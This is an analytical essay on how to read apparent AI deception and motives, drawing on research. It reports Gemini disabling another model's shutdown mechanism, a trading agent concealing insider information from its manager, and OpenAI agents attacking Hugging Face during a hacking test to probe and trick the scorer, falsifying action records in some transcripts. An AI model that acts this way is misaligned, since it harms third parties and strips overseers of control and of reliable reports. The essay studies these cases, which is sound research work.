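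A newer result is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash could disable the mechanism for shutting down another model. It did so in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with that model. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed their goals, but Song, one of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. To establish loyalty, the rate would also have to be lower for models with which Gemini had no such history, and even then Gemini might have been acting out a familiar kind of story.

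### Four mistakes about deception

Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and then deny it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses this example to show that an observer can see what looks like a cover-up when nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. He describes four mistakes that researchers can make:

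| Mistake | What the observer sees | What she wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason | It had made that choice, or had that reason, at the time |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | It favoured the false answer |
| Utility misattribution | The model favours a false answer | It does so because misleading someone pays |
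| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads someone when that pays | It came up with the aim or the strategy itself |

He tested for them in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models that anyone can download. This let him read the probability a model gave to each answer before it chose one.

For the first mistake, he told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that it was done. Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When he asked what the choice had been, the answers were spread across the ten options. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So a model that names different options at different times hasn't necessarily lied or changed its mind.

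The second mistake arises because models usually pick their words partly at random, much as Ruth makes tea 12% of the time although she prefers coffee. Shkolnikov asked models questions about an equipment log and found that they sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher probability.

He adapted an existing scenario about a trading program called Alpha to find out whether a false answer was partly meant to mislead. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. In one version Amy doesn't know what prompted the trade, and in the other she already knows about the tip. The answer doesn't affect the gains, so money is not a reason to give a false one.

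On average, the models' preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't already know. Most of this came from one way of asking the question:

| Framing | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, where "no" conceals the tip | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negative, where "yes" conceals the tip | 8 points | 1 point |

The difference between the two framings could mean that describing Amy as ignorant makes a model more likely to answer "no" to any question. That would increase the effect under the positive framing and reduce it under the negative one. If the two influences add up, concealment accounts for about 33 points in Gemma and the tendency to answer "no" for about 26. In Qwen, the figures are 13 and 12.

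Even the part that remains after this correction might not be due to deception. The sentence describing what Amy knows also repeats that Alpha received the tip early, which is what she asks about. A model may answer more truthfully simply because it has just read the answer again. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up that varied the description of Amy's knowledge, but it was inconclusive.

He also gave Alpha the goal of maximising returns. A model pursuing that goal should conceal more when concealment protects the gains and less when it forfeits them. But the goal increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. He treats this result as exploratory because the models failed checks on whether they understood the rules about money.

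On the fourth mistake, he compared giving a model a motive for concealment with also telling it how to conceal the tip. The explicit strategy raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. So the motive alone didn't produce the same behaviour, although the models may be able to devise such strategies in other situations.

This preprint is by one author who tested two model families, so the exact figures may not hold for other models, and his distinctions are more useful. His strongest claim is that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive aim belongs to the model itself, because the aim could have come from its training, its prompt or the software around it. But people's aims also have causes, and we still consider those aims their own. For predicting behaviour, whether an aim persists when the prompt changes matters more than where it came from.

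### What did OpenAI's agents want from Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills. Someone who knew only this might guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

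An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and listed the reasons each had given:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
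| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since most agents gave both of the first two reasons, the list can't show which mattered more. The analyst also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

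The agents' beliefs support the same conclusion. Many were confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also found another way to produce the answer the test required, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it, although OpenAI had no such check. An observer who didn't know about this false belief would have struggled to explain why the agents cared about the scorer, just as an observer can't tell why Alice calls in poker without knowing what she thinks Bob holds.

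The analysis calls for caution, partly because the AI analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the analyst often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which is some reason to trust it more than the records of their actions.

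The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model under different circumstances, the experiment that would have helped most, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. If an agent learned that the scorer accepted any correct answer, however obtained, it should lose interest in Hugging Face if it wanted only to pass, but might carry on if it wanted solutions for some other reason.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the others. This looked altruistic, but several had already decided that their own chances of success were close to zero, so they were giving up little. We can learn little about the strength of a motive from an act that requires so little sacrifice, as with people who paid 2 cents to destroy someone else's dollar. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some cases, so they may have treated each other's requests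 as instructions.

OpenAI set the scope of the August inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The inquiry did not cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future inquiries to examine both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

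### Does the motive matter if the harm is the same?

The break-in at Hugging Face would have looked the same whether the agents wanted answers, a passing score or to help each other. Shkolnikov considers the attack strong evidence that such systems are dangerous and hard to control, but not evidence that they are malicious, because the test gave the agents their goal and the surrounding software kept them working on it. He doesn't think this makes deceptive behaviour harmless, and points out that old poker programs cost gamblers money without any intention to deceive. Google DeepMind regards the shutdown results as a sign that unclear instructions could cause accidents, even if the models weren't pursuing aims of their own.

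Reward-seekers could also do great harm without scheming. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a broader class of systems, which includes reward-seekers, risks some of the same catastrophic outcomes as schemers and is more likely to arise, though easier to defend against at first. If these systems became vastly more capable than people, they would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

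A company can therefore restrict what its systems are able to do without first determining their motives, but it needs to know those motives to choose a lasting remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that is unsure of its priorities, but a schemer would follow them only while doing so served its goals. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeker not to misbehave may teach it only that graders now reward something else.

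An AI system's motives also affect whether its good behaviour is a reason to trust it. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* thinks that a system seeking reward, or something close to it, would probably behave in use much as it did in training. If so, months of good behaviour in testing would be a reason to give such a system more freedom. They would not be a reason to give a schemer more freedom, because it would have behaved well in order to get it.
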